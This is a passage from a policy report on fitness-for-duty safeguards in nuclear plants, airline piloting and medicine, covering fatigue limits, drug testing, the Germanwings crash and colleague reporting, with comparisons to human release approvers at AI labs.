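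A shift within the legal limits can still leave someone impaired. A worker who gets up an hour and a half before a 16-hour shift has been awake for 17.5 hours by the end of it. Dawson and Reid found that 17 hours awake impairs performance about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, which would fail the plant's own breath test. The limits also can't ensure that anyone sleeps, so a parent with a sick baby can keep every rule and arrive exhausted. Plants are therefore not allowed to assume that someone is fit merely because their hours were within the limits.

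### Waivers and declarations of fatigue

Plants can waive the hour limits only to deal with a threat to safety or security, not because a project is late or an idle reactor is losing money. An operations or security shift manager, or a senior site manager, must decide that the waiver is necessary, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. The eCFR text also requires a supervisor to assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant to record its reasons for the waiver.

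The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* gives the example of four people repairing broken equipment that is important to public safety, in two teams that alternate 12-hour shifts until the job is done. The manager has to decide only once that the job justifies a waiver, but a supervisor must reassess each person before every shift. This makes sense because the need for the repair stays the same while the crew gets more tired.

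Anyone working under a waiver of the hour limits who says they are too tired to work safely must stop the covered work immediately. If the job legally requires somebody to be there, the plant must find a replacement at once. The worker may do other tasks if a fatigue assessment shows they are fit for them, but needs at least ten hours off before returning to the covered work. The plant can't overrule the worker on the grounds that the repair is urgent.

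Workers not on a waiver can also declare themselves too tired to work, which leads to a fatigue assessment or ten hours' rest. The assessor must consider how long the person has been awake, any sleep debt built up over several days, and the time of day, since alertness falls at night. A supervisor may carry out this assessment, although the rule bars supervisors from judging their own staff's fitness in other cases. This exception seems a weakness, because a short-staffed supervisor has a reason to find a tired worker fit.

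### Who approves a restart

A reactor that has shut down for refuelling or repairs needs approval to restart. Typically the plant manager authorises the restart after senior staff have reviewed the work, and a shift manager with an NRC licence directs it from the control room. The hour limits apply to the shift manager, but they apply to the plant manager only if authorising a restart counts as "directing" the operation of equipment. The rule's definition of directing requires direct involvement in carrying out the work, so a plant manager who gives approval in a meeting and leaves the operation to others seems not to be covered.

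The hour limits apply to anyone who does covered work, whatever their title. If the plant manager did a covered job, the plant would have to count all their other work for it in that period, including meetings and paperwork. An NRC page about the rule includes the question of whether it was meant to curtail supervisors' "professional time", the extra hours that companies traditionally expect of managers. The text of the rule makes no exception for such time when a shift manager spends it in a management meeting.

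The limits are also loosest just before a restart. For the first 60 days of an outage, when the reactor is shut down, the 54-hour average and the usual days off don't apply to work on the outage, though the daily limits and minimum breaks still do. Operators need only three days off in every 15, so they can work twelve 12-hour shifts in that time, an average of 67 hours a week. Maintenance workers need only one day off in seven, so they can work 72 hours a week for more than eight weeks.

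The NRC can relax the limits further for a particular plant. Palisades in Michigan shut down in 2022, and its owner later began preparing to restart it. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*, the NRC let some Palisades staff work under the looser outage limits for 60 days. In return, the company promised them two weeks averaging no more than 48 hours each over Christmas 2025. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026) describes a second exemption for March and April. An AI lab could also schedule two lighter weeks around a period of very long hours, although this would not make the long shifts safe.

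There is no limit on the plant manager's hours, but other safeguards reduce the danger. A reactor's licence specifies which equipment must be working before the reactor can start, so the manager has limited discretion. The control room operators have had at least the legal minimum of rest, and they can shut the reactor down if something goes wrong. The chief executive of an AI lab has fewer fixed conditions to rely on when approving a release, and nobody can fully reverse the decision. The nuclear rule is therefore a good model for the on-call staff who stop and restart training runs, but a much weaker one for the person who makes the final decision on a release.

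### Reporting a colleague

Behavioural observation covers both groups. Workers are trained to recognise impairment and must score at least 80 per cent in an examination at the end of the training. About once a year, they take a refresher course or another examination. They must report any concern about a colleague to the people named in the plant's policy, and don't have to diagnose or prove the problem first.

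If someone appears impaired, the plant must immediately stop them from doing covered work, and what happens next depends on the likely cause. Signs of substance abuse lead to drug and alcohol tests, though a breath test is enough if the only sign is a smell of alcohol. If the plant is certain that tiredness is the only cause, it arranges a fatigue assessment. For anything else, such as confusion after a change of medicine or acute distress after a death, a qualified professional has to decide whether the person is fit to return. The plant removes the person first because an impaired operator could make a mistake before the assessment, whereas if the suspicion is wrong, the plant loses a few hours of that person's work.

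The duty to report also covers people in authority. A mechanic must report a plant manager who appears drunk, and if an NRC inspector seems unfit, the plant must escort the inspector and notify the agency. Federal law forbids retaliation against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, but neither that law nor the duty to report removes the mechanic's fear of the consequences.

The most useful part for an AI lab to copy would be the routine that follows a report. Workers at a nuclear plant know where to take a concern about a colleague, and that a specialist or a trained assessor will look into it. An AI researcher who thinks a senior colleague looks ill before a release meeting currently has to decide whom to tell, and may worry about ruining that colleague's career over nothing.

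### What the annual figures count

Plants reported that 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the highest total in five years, and that they caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. Moltzen takes both figures from an NRC presentation. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) says that attempts to cheat make up 25 to 30 per cent of drug testing violations each year. The 2025 figures fit that range if the 1,174 include the 293.

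A higher total doesn't necessarily mean more workers are using drugs. Plants may have tested more people or become better at spotting fake urine. The NRC also added several opioids and MDMA to the required tests in 2022, so plants can now catch people the old tests would have missed.

Plants tested 148,357 people in 2017, and 1,143 of them (0.77 per cent) tested positive or refused, according to draft results published by SAMHSA, a US health agency. The positive rate in random tests was 0.44 per cent. Plants identified about two-thirds of these 1,143 people through tests before granting them access.

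The NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* is older still, but it gives results for each type of test. That year, 1.41 per cent of pre-access tests and 0.39 per cent of random tests were positive, as were 138 of the 883 for-cause tests (nearly 16 per cent). A for-cause test, which is prompted by suspicion, was thus about 40 times as likely to be positive as a random one. But random tests caught more people, 204, because plants did almost 52,000 of them. The two methods probably find different people, since colleagues have nothing to report when a worker hides drug or alcohol use well.

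Those 138 positives are the closest available figure to a count of cases found by observation, but they are a poor substitute. The category then also included tests after accidents, and some for-cause tests follow a tip from outside. The count also leaves out people whom colleagues reported for exhaustion, illness or grief, which drug tests don't detect. Plants keep records of fatigue assessments and workers' declarations, but the NRC's published test results can't show how many impaired people their colleagues noticed or missed.

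The figures also can't show how much safer testing has made the plants, because every American plant has to test and there are no similar plants without testing to compare them with. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used data from 2016 to 2019 to develop measures for the NRC that compare violation rates and random testing rates. These could reveal an unusual plant but not the effect of testing itself, since every plant in the data was already testing.

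The records also don't show whether testing deters drug use. If one worker in 200 tests positive, testing may have deterred many others, or few nuclear workers would have used drugs anyway. To learn whether the rule prevents accidents, researchers would need to link tests, hours and fatigue reports to errors at work, and serious errors are so rare that even a large study might not detect an effect.

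### Canada's dispute over random tests

Random testing is the most contested part of the system because the person tested has done nothing to arouse suspicion. In 2020 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission told high-security nuclear sites to test people in safety-critical jobs for drugs and alcohol before they started and at random afterwards. The commission estimated that the requirement covered about 10 per cent of the 12,000 workers at Canadian nuclear facilities, according to Lancaster House's *Federal Court of Appeal upholds pre-placement and random drug and alcohol testing*.

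Four unions and six workers went to court. According to Lawyers for Employers' *Federal Court of Appeal Upholds Drug and Alcohol Testing*, they mostly did not challenge tests that follow an incident or a reasonable suspicion. They argued that the other two kinds violated the Canadian Charter's protections of liberty and security of the person, privacy against unreasonable searches, and equality. They also argued that the commission's decision was unreasonable under administrative law.

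Unions had won an earlier case in 2013, when the Supreme Court of Canada ruled six to three against Irving, a company that had imposed random breath tests at a paper mill. According to Bennett Jones' *The Supreme Court of Canada Provides Guidance on Random Alcohol Testing* (2013), the court held that even in a dangerous workplace such a policy must be a "proportionate response" that balances safety against privacy. Irving needed evidence of a problem as well as a dangerous workplace, and the court found that eight alcohol incidents in 15 years did not justify testing everyone.

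The nuclear regulator argued from its duty to prevent unreasonable risk. An accident at one of the plants it regulates could harm people far beyond the site, and it argued that it shouldn't have to wait for a drunk operator to cause one. It limited the tests to jobs with a direct and immediate influence on nuclear safety, and it imposed them under a law passed by Parliament, whereas Irving had acted on its own as an employer.

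Canada's Federal Court upheld the tests in June 2023, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed on 6 November 2024 in *Power Workers' Union v. Canada (Attorney General)*. LeBlanc's judgment for the appeal court held that the regulator could make testing a condition of a plant's licence. According to MLT Aikins' *Safety-critical workers*, the court reasoned that people who take safety-critical jobs in a highly regulated industry have a "diminished expectation of privacy" and that the public has a strong interest in safety.

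On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal, according to BLG's *Drug and alcohol testing in Canada* (2025). That ended the case and left the testing requirements in force, but it doesn't mean the Supreme Court endorsed the lower court's reasoning.

The courts decided that the regulator may require random tests, but not whether the tests work. The unions' objections still carry weight as policy arguments. A random urine test can reveal weekend drug use, requires people to give a bodily sample, and may find nobody in a small group with few drug users. The regulator's best reply is that testing on suspicion depends on somebody noticing signs, and at Watts Bar nobody acted on any. If an AI lab in Canada introduced random tests on its own initiative, its legal position would look more like Irving's than the nuclear regulator's.

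### The American plan to test less

In June 2026 the NRC proposed changes to Part 26 under an executive order by President Trump that told it to reduce regulatory burdens. The main change would halve the random testing rate, from 50 to 25 per cent a year, for most of the plants' direct employees. The rate would stay at 50 per cent for contractors, licensed operators, guards, testing programme staff and supervisors who direct safety or security work. Moltzen estimates that this would mean about 12,600 fewer tests a year.

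The NRC bases this on about 35 years of results, in which contractors have tested positive two to three times as often as employees. New York State objected that the agency had given no substantive analysis of the effects of halving the testing. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also criticised the changes.

New York is right that employees may test positive so rarely partly because they expect to be tested. If so, a low positive rate under the present rule doesn't show that a weaker rule would be enough. Under the proposal, an employee's chance of being picked for testing at least once in a year would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. The NRC has halved the testing rate once before, from 100 to 50 per cent in 1994, and a careful study of that change would be better evidence than the low positive rate alone. However, the Watts Bar case doesn't count against the proposal, because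 licensed operators would keep their present testing rate.

Some of the changes would make the tests harder to cheat. Plants could test saliva on every occasion, and a saliva sample is much harder to swap for a fake because someone watches the donor give it. Plants could also treat an admission of taking another person's prescription medicine as a violation, without first having to find clinical signs of abuse.

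The changes would also require workers to take refresher training every two years instead of every year. A professional could judge someone's fitness by video if a trained person was in the room to notice what a camera can't convey, such as alcohol on the breath. During a storm or an epidemic that kept staff on site, plants could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days without asking for an exemption. This would make permanent an arrangement that the NRC allowed case by case during the Covid-19 pandemic.

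Plants would also stop sending the NRC annual reports on waivers and fatigue. The agency says waivers have been few and have declined since 2009, and that inspectors could still see the records. But inspectors have to ask for them, and the NRC is losing staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that in April the agency had already retired its separate inspection procedure for fitness for duty. Its inspectors will still sample the subject as part of broader security checks.

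The NRC seems not to have adopted the fitness proposal by October 2026. That month it completed a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order. Until the NRC adopts the proposal, plants must keep testing at the 50 per cent rate and reporting their waivers each year.

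## Airline pilots: reporting oneself unfit to fly

Nuclear plants can remove a worker after a failed test or a colleague's warning. Airlines also test pilots for alcohol and drugs and limit their hours, but between medical examinations they depend mainly on pilots to report that they are ill or exhausted. Pilots who do so may lose pay and, if the illness lasts, their careers. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, who had hidden a psychiatric illness from his airline, deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

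### What pilots must declare, and when

*Prohibition on operations during medical deficiency* (eCFR, 1997) bars American pilots who need a medical certificate from serving as required crew if they know, or have "reason to know", of a condition that would disqualify them from holding it. The rule therefore still applies to a pilot who ignores obvious symptoms. It also bars pilots from flying while taking disqualifying medicine.

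Before they fly, airline pilots must also state that they are fit for duty, under section 117.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The FAA (2015), which regulates US aviation, says they must do this in writing before each flight, so a pilot with four short flights in a day makes four statements. Its guidance allows them to do this by signing the papers that release the flight. If a pilot reports being too tired to continue, the airline must find a replacement and, as with a nuclear worker on a waiver, can't insist that the job is urgent.

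Repeating the declaration lets a pilot who was fit in the morning withdraw before the last flight of the evening. But because the wording is the same each time, signing can also become a habit, and a tired pilot may sign without thinking about whether they are fit to fly.

The FAA teaches pilots to judge their own fitness to fly with a checklist called IMSAFE, which stands for illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and emotion. It covers more than a drug test, but only the pilot sees the answers.

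Periodic medical examinations allow someone other than the pilot to judge the pilot's fitness. US airline pilots renew their medical certificates every year, or every six months once they are over 40, according to BEA's *Final Report* (2016), the French investigators' account of the Germanwings crash. Examiners ask about past psychiatric trouble and judge a pilot's present state of mind from conversation and behaviour. They depend heavily on what the pilot tells them, and an illness that begins a week after the examination may go unexamined for most of a year. A US pilot found to have concealed a condition faces a fine of up to $250,000.

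The downside of disclosing a condition is more certain. When the BEA wrote its report, a US pilot who started taking an antidepressant had to be stable on it for six months before the FAA would consider issuing a certificate. In 2014 the FAA granted 191 special certificates of the highest class to pilots with depression, anxiety and certain other psychiatric conditions, and refused 160. Some of the refused applicants may have given up, since FAA officials said that most people they turned down did not appeal or did not send the further information requested. Still, a pilot who mentioned a low mood could not count on keeping the job.

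### What the Germanwings co-pilot's doctors knew

The co-pilot had disclosed an earlier illness, or at least had failed to hide it. In August 2008, shortly before starting basic training, he developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts. He suspended training that November, and in April 2009 Lufthansa's aeromedical centre declined to renew his medical certificate. It issued a new one that July, after a psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, on the condition that it would become invalid if he relapsed. The centre's examiners knew this history and saw him regularly, but the condition did not require them to involve a psychiatrist again. He passed his last examination in July 2014.

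About five months later he began to complain of poor sleep and failing eyesight, for which several eye specialists could find no physical cause. On 17 February 2015 one doctor signed him off work for eight days, and another referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist for an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder. A week later a psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant.

On 10 March the doctor who had made the referral suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Two days later the same doctor signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. On 16 March the psychiatrist prescribed another antidepressant and sleeping medicine.

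The co-pilot never gave Germanwings three of his sick notes, including one that covered 19 days. He did take sick leave from 22 to 24 February and from 16 to 22 March, so the airline knew he had been unwell but not what was wrong. Short absences look like ordinary illness, so these may have helped him hide the rest. He flew on 35 days between the start of December and the crash. European rules required him to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner, but he did neither.

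None of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern about his mental state. The BEA notes that two airline pilots may fly together only a few times, which gives them little chance to notice a gradual change. On 24 March he waited until the captain had left the cockpit, kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps.

The investigators could not establish everything the doctors knew, because the doctors and the co-pilot's relatives exercised their right to refuse interviews. The BEA thinks the doctors who treated him in those last weeks probably knew he was a pilot and probably assumed he would stay at home once they had signed him off work. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that the records were consistent with psychotic depression, but they could not make a firm diagnosis.

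### Why nobody told the airline

German law did not require the doctors to warn anyone. A doctor who unlawfully disclosed a patient's secret could go to prison for up to a year. Another section of the criminal code excused people who broke the law to avert an imminent danger, if the interest they protected substantially outweighed the one they harmed. The doctors could perhaps have relied on it, but the code did not define "imminent danger", so they would have had to decide for themselves whether a man they had just told not to work posed one.

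Doctors also had an incentive to stay silent. They risked prosecution and the loss of the right to practise if they reported a harmless patient, but broke no rule by failing to report a dangerous one. The BEA surveyed practice in other countries and found that doctors without a clear definition of a threat tended to report only obvious ones. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report dangerous patients and have rules specifically about pilots.

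The co-pilot was therefore the only person with a clear duty to report his illness, which may have distorted his judgement. But the BEA found that he knew he was unwell, since he kept seeing doctors and wrote to his psychiatrist about taking extra medication. Teaching him to recognise his symptoms would probably have made no difference.

He also had a lot to lose financially. He had borrowed about €41,000 towards his €60,000 share of the cost of his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, the airline's insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, roughly enough to cover his share of the training but not his lost salary. In an email in December 2014, he wrote that the condition on his certificate was making it hard to buy more insurance. His medical record from 2009 therefore meant that he stood to lose more money if he was honest about his health a second time.

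The BEA made eleven recommendations. It wanted regulators to set specific follow-up for pilots with a psychiatric history, and to define when pilots could fly on antidepressants under supervision. It wanted doctors to be required to report patients whose health was very likely to endanger the public, and to be legally protected when they did. It also wanted airlines to reduce the financial damage of losing a licence and to promote support from fellow pilots.

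The BEA asked the authorities to adopt these measures together because some could do harm if adopted alone. For example, if doctors had to report unfit pilots while those pilots still risked losing their livelihood, pilots might stop seeing doctors.

It did not recommend full psychiatric testing for every pilot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 pilots in 100,000 are dangerous, and that a test catches eight of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The regulator would then ground about 2,000 healthy pilots, or 250 for each dangerous one it caught. Real results might be worse, because a pilot determined to keep flying can give reassuring answers.

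### Help from fellow pilots

European airlines must offer pilots a support programme. The rule took effect on 14 February 2021, after a six-month postponement, according to the Swedish regulator's guidance (Transportstyrelsen, *Implementeringsstöd Support Programme*, 2021). It applies to commercial airlines of every size, as Pantin explained for the German regulator (*Peer Support Programmes*, 2020). Britain has kept its own version, the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.215 Support programme*, which calls for "proactive and non-punitive" help with any problem that could affect a pilot's ability to fly safely.

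Most programmes rely on peers, trained people with professional experience similar to that of the pilot seeking help. Captain Paul Reuter, who chairs the European Pilot Peer Support Initiative, argues that pilots tend to mistrust medical and psychological assessments and talk more openly to one another (Reuter, 2020, *Confidentiality, Trust and Much More*). A pilot, or sometimes a worried relative, contacts the programme. A peer listens and can bring in a psychologist or other professional, and the pilot may get temporary relief from flying.

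The programme keeps the pilot's identity from the airline. *Annex III to ED Decision 2018/012/R* (2018), guidance from the EU safety agency EASA, allows the airline to receive only anonymised data, such as yearly totals, and to use them only to manage safety. The UK CAA's guidance, *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.215(b) Support programme*, makes an exception if the pilot specifically consents.

Confidentiality ends when a case raises a serious safety concern. The airline and the programme must agree beforehand how to handle such cases, and the programme must be able to refer the pilot to an aeromedical examiner. EASA also wants the programme's mental health professionals to learn when they should disclose information because of an "immediate and evident safety threat".

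EASA does not list the conditions that count as serious. A pilot who is sleeping badly after a divorce and agrees to take leave could probably remain anonymous, while one with suspected psychosis who intends to fly the next morning should not. The decision is harder when a pilot promises to stop drinking but has broken that promise before. Other pilots will stop calling if peers escalate too readily, but a peer who waits for certainty may act too late.

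A pilot who joins a peer support programme must still seek aeromedical advice when their health declines. They can talk to a peer in confidence about depression, but that conversation doesn't clear them to fly.

Peer support might not have prevented the Germanwings crash. The airline's pilots could already call the Mayday Foundation, a confidential service that helped 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines each year, but the BEA found no record that the co-pilot had called. The BEA could not get precise figures on how much pilots used such programmes or how well they worked, partly because the programmes protect users' privacy.

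### How many pilots keep quiet

The best-known American evidence comes from *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), in which William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots online. About 56 per cent said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate, and about 27 per cent said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire for the same reason.

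The sample was large, but pilots chose whether to take part, and those with a bad experience of the medical system may have been more likely to answer. The sample also included pilots who didn't fly for airlines. Hoffman's figures therefore can't establish that 56 per cent of airline pilots avoid doctors. They are even weaker evidence that those pilots are unfit to fly, since someone who once put off seeing a doctor about a sore knee could be included. Still, more than 2,000 pilots admitted to avoiding care, so the practice is not limited to a few reckless people.

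Other studies have found similar results. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3 per cent did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. For *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*, Cross, Wallace and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 US commercial pilots and found that they did not report mental health problems or trust the process for handling them. These interviews can explain why pilots don't report problems, but the sample is too small to estimate how many don't.

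An older set of records is closer to actual decisions. Between 1992 and 1997, 1,200 pilots called a US medical advice service after their doctors had diagnosed depression and advised antidepressants. About 60 per cent said they would refuse the medicine and keep flying, about 15 per cent planned to take it without telling the FAA, and 25 per cent intended to take sick leave and return after medical clearance. The FAA did not let pilots fly on antidepressants at the time, and the records cover only pilots who were worried enough to call.

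Post-mortem tests can detect medication use without relying on pilots to admit it. The BEA cites a 2003 study of 61 pilots who had died in US accidents with a common kind of antidepressant in their bodies. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA, and only three of those had reported taking such a drug. The tests can't show whether the illness or the medicine caused any of the crashes.

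*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that unreported health problems contributed to at least 5 per cent of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015. General aviation is mostly private flying. Airline pilots must meet stricter medical standards and fly with a second pilot, so the share for airlines could be quite different.

American lawmakers and advisers to the FAA have tried to make disclosure less risky for pilots. In 2024 an FAA advisory committee recommended a non-punitive way for pilots to disclose mental health conditions and looser rules on reporting talking therapy. The Mental Health in Aviation Act, as the House of Representatives passed it in September 2025, would give the FAA two years to revise its rules to encourage pilots to seek care and disclose. Even if the rules change, pilots who have spent years hiding a condition may wait to see what happens to the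 first colleagues who come forward.

### Reporting an error instead of an illness

Pilots have had a safer way to report their mistakes since 1976. Two years earlier, an airliner had hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, but their warning had not reached anyone outside their company. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now collects such warnings from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it for the FAA so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

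A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a form with an account of the event and their name and contact details. Analysts may call with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot, return the part of the form with the name as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. The FAA can still learn of the mistake from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, and the incident did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence. A pilot who knowingly flew after drinking would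 get no protection.

The FAA can offer this bargain for an error because the error is over. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude one day may be safe the next, and the report could stop somebody else from making the same mistake. A pilot with untreated psychosis is still ill after reporting it, so no regulator can promise that pilot an unchanged working life in return for honesty, though it can promise fair treatment, an income and a way back to flying. Tiredness falls somewhere between the two, since a pilot who admits to flying exhausted last week may have recovered by now.

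The number of reports can't measure how dangerous flying is. Several people may report the same event, and unnoticed mistakes go unreported. Pilots also have the strongest reason to file when they think the FAA may already know. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 30 per cent of them, then make 800 the next year and report half. Reports would rise from 300 to 400 while errors fell by a fifth. A manager who treated the increase as bad news might discourage pilots from reporting honestly.

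### What would make pilots speak up

In the French survey, 54 per cent of pilots said they would report psychological symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their careers. This is encouraging, but the figure includes pilots with no symptoms to report, and it is easier to say in a survey that one would report symptoms than to tell an examiner about them. Airlines also cannot give such a complete guarantee.

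An airline can protect a pilot's income. The BEA described how the company that runs France's nuclear power stations offers employees it finds unfit another post at the same salary. EASA also suggests alternative jobs and better insurance for pilots. Common sense and the fears pilots report strongly support such protection, but neither the BEA nor EASA compared how often people reported illness with and without it.

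Pilots also need a realistic prospect of returning to work. Australia began letting pilots fly on antidepressants in 1987. The BEA cites a ten-year study that matched 481 pilots and other certificate holders taking these drugs with people who were not. The treated group had 18 accidents and the untreated group had 15, a difference that chance could easily explain. But there were so few accidents that the true rate in the treated group could have been anything from about 40 per cent lower to more than twice as high, assuming the two groups were the same size and flew similar amounts. The study supports letting some treated pilots fly, but it did not test whether the policy made pilots more honest.

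Confidentiality probably helps as well. Pilots have sent NASA a very large number of error reports, but they get both confidentiality and a possible waiver of punishment, so it is unclear from the number of reports which matters more.

None of these measures helps pilots who don't know they are unfit. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review, reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. The volunteers in the sleep experiments similarly overestimated their own fitness.

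An AI lab could offer release approvers who report themselves unfit better terms than an airline can offer its pilots. An approver has no medical licence to lose and could return to work the next day without an examination. The main risk to the approver would be looking weak, which insurance can't cover.

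## Doctors: reporting an impaired colleague

Medicine relies more on colleagues to report illness than airlines do, which depend mainly on pilots to report their own. Colleagues work beside a doctor every day and may notice slurred speech or odd prescriptions before any official does. Many places legally require them to report an impaired doctor. Yet DesRoches, Rao and colleagues found in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010) that about a third of American doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague did not report them.

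### Who must report, and when

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, makes reporting an impaired colleague an ethical duty in its code. Many US states also make it a legal duty when alcohol, drugs or illness leave a doctor unable to practise safely.

A doctor's illness alone does not trigger the duty to report. The AMA's *Physician Responsibilities to Colleagues with Illness, Disability or Impairment* (2022) explains that many doctors with a health condition can practise responsibly with treatment or adjustments to their work. The American College of Physicians also holds that an ill doctor isn't necessarily impaired, and it lists "profound fatigue" among the causes of impairment, according to Medical Xpress (2019). A surgeon with well-controlled diabetes may therefore be fit to operate when a healthy surgeon who has been up for two nights is not.

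Section 141 of Australia's national law on reporting obliges registered health practitioners to report another practitioner if, in the course of their work, they form a "reasonable belief" that the person has behaved in certain ways, according to MIPS, which insures doctors. Meridian Lawyers lists impairment, intoxication at work, sexual misconduct and serious departures from professional standards, and adds that rumour and speculation don't amount to a reasonable belief. A nurse who has only heard that a surgeon drinks would not have to report it, but one who smelled alcohol on the surgeon in the operating theatre probably would. Ahpra, the national regulator, warns that a promise not to disparage a former employer doesn't remove the duty.

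Practitioners who treat other practitioners have a lighter duty and must report a patient only if they believe that person is placing the public at substantial risk of harm. Ahpra (2020) traced this higher threshold to amendments passed in 2019. It reduces the risk that practitioners will avoid doctors who would have to report them, which the Germanwings investigators feared pilots might do.

Few Australian practitioners are reported for impairment under these duties. Ahpra's *Health practitioners encouraged to seek advice about their own health* (2019) counted 15,858 complaints and reports of all kinds in 2018/19. Of these, 1,807 were mandatory reports, and about 420 of those concerned impairment, among more than 700,000 registered practitioners. The figures don't show how many colleagues noticed a problem and didn't report it, which researchers can learn only by asking them.

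### What American doctors did

In 2009, DesRoches and colleagues sent a questionnaire about reporting impaired colleagues to 500 randomly chosen doctors in each of seven specialties, including surgery, anaesthesiology and psychiatry. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 (64 per cent) replied.

Sixty-four per cent of respondents completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague, and some of the rest "somewhat" agreed. About 69 per cent felt at least somewhat prepared to deal with an impaired colleague.

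Seventeen per cent, or 309 doctors, had direct personal knowledge in the previous three years of an impaired or incompetent doctor where they worked. Sixty-seven per cent of them had reported the most recent such doctor to a hospital, professional society or other authority.

The researchers also asked all 309 whether they had failed to report someone in those three years for any of seven reasons. Nineteen per cent had not reported because they thought somebody else was taking care of the problem, 15 per cent because they thought nothing would happen, and 12 per cent because they feared retribution. Ten per cent had not considered it their responsibility, and 9 per cent had expected the punishment to be excessive. The other two reasons, at 8 per cent each, were not knowing how to report and believing that the same thing could easily happen to them (American Medical News, 2010). These percentages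 include doctors who had never failed to report anyone, so each reason was more common among those who had failed to report.

Reporting also varied with where doctors worked and trained. About three-quarters of those in hospitals and medical schools who knew of a case reported it, but only 44 per cent of those working alone or with one partner did. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report, or may fear losing referrals. US graduates reported in 73 per cent of cases and doctors who had trained abroad in 45 per cent, perhaps because those trained abroad felt more vulnerable to retaliation.

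The true rate of reporting may be lower than 67 per cent, since some doctors would not admit to staying silent. The survey also combined impairment with incompetence, and the researchers could not check whether the colleagues were unfit.

One colleague's failure to report a problem matters less if another colleague reports it. If three colleagues know about a problem and each independently has a 67 per cent chance of reporting it, at least one will do so 96 per cent of the time. But the most common reason for not reporting was the belief that somebody else was already acting, so the three decisions are probably not independent. Members of a safety committee at an AI lab could all notice that the chair was unwell and each leave the reporting to the others.

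### What doctors say they would do

An earlier American survey of 1,662 doctors found an even wider gap between belief and behaviour. While 96 per cent accepted the duty to report, 45 per cent of those who had encountered an impaired or incompetent colleague had not reported them, according to Relias Media's *Physicians may not report their impaired colleagues*.

A later paper, *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians* (Geuijen, de Rond and colleagues, 2020), reports a survey of 1,685 Dutch doctors about colleagues who might be using alcohol or drugs at work. Ninety-seven per cent said they would act on a suspicion, but of the 487 who had ever had one, only 65 per cent had acted. Almost everyone considered drinking at work unacceptable, but doctors with stricter views were no more likely to have acted. Teaching AI lab staff that nobody should approve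 a release while drunk might therefore produce few extra reports.

Weenink, Westert and colleagues surveyed ten Dutch health professions in *Am I my brother's keeper?* and found that 69 per cent of people who had encountered an impaired or incompetent colleague had acted. Only about 17 per cent of these had gone to an authority such as the organisation's board or the health inspectorate. The 69 per cent resembles the American figure but measures something different, because about half of those with a suspicion had spoken to the colleague directly, which DesRoches and colleagues would not have counted as a report. The Dutch percentages are also less reliable than the American ones, because fewer than three in ten of the people approached answered the survey.

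Informal action did sometimes lead to change. Those who had acted said the colleague began an improvement plan in 29 per cent of cases and left the job in 24 per cent. About 12 per cent said nothing had come of it.

### Doubt, loyalty and fear

Among those in Weenink and colleagues' survey who had not acted, the main reason was that they could not prove the problem (38.5 per cent). DesRoches and colleagues did not include doubt among the seven reasons they offered, so their results may understate its importance. In a 2024 survey of 1,017 US doctors, 53 per cent said they might not report incompetence or unethical behaviour because they were unsure what they had seen or heard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Professional dilemmas physicians face*.

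Suspected drinking or drug use seems especially hard to report. In *Dealing with professional misconduct by colleagues in home care*, a survey of Dutch nursing staff, about half of respondents considered it difficult to raise suspected substance abuse, compared with about a third for substandard care. Unlike a wrong dose, a smell of alcohol leaves no record that others can check later.

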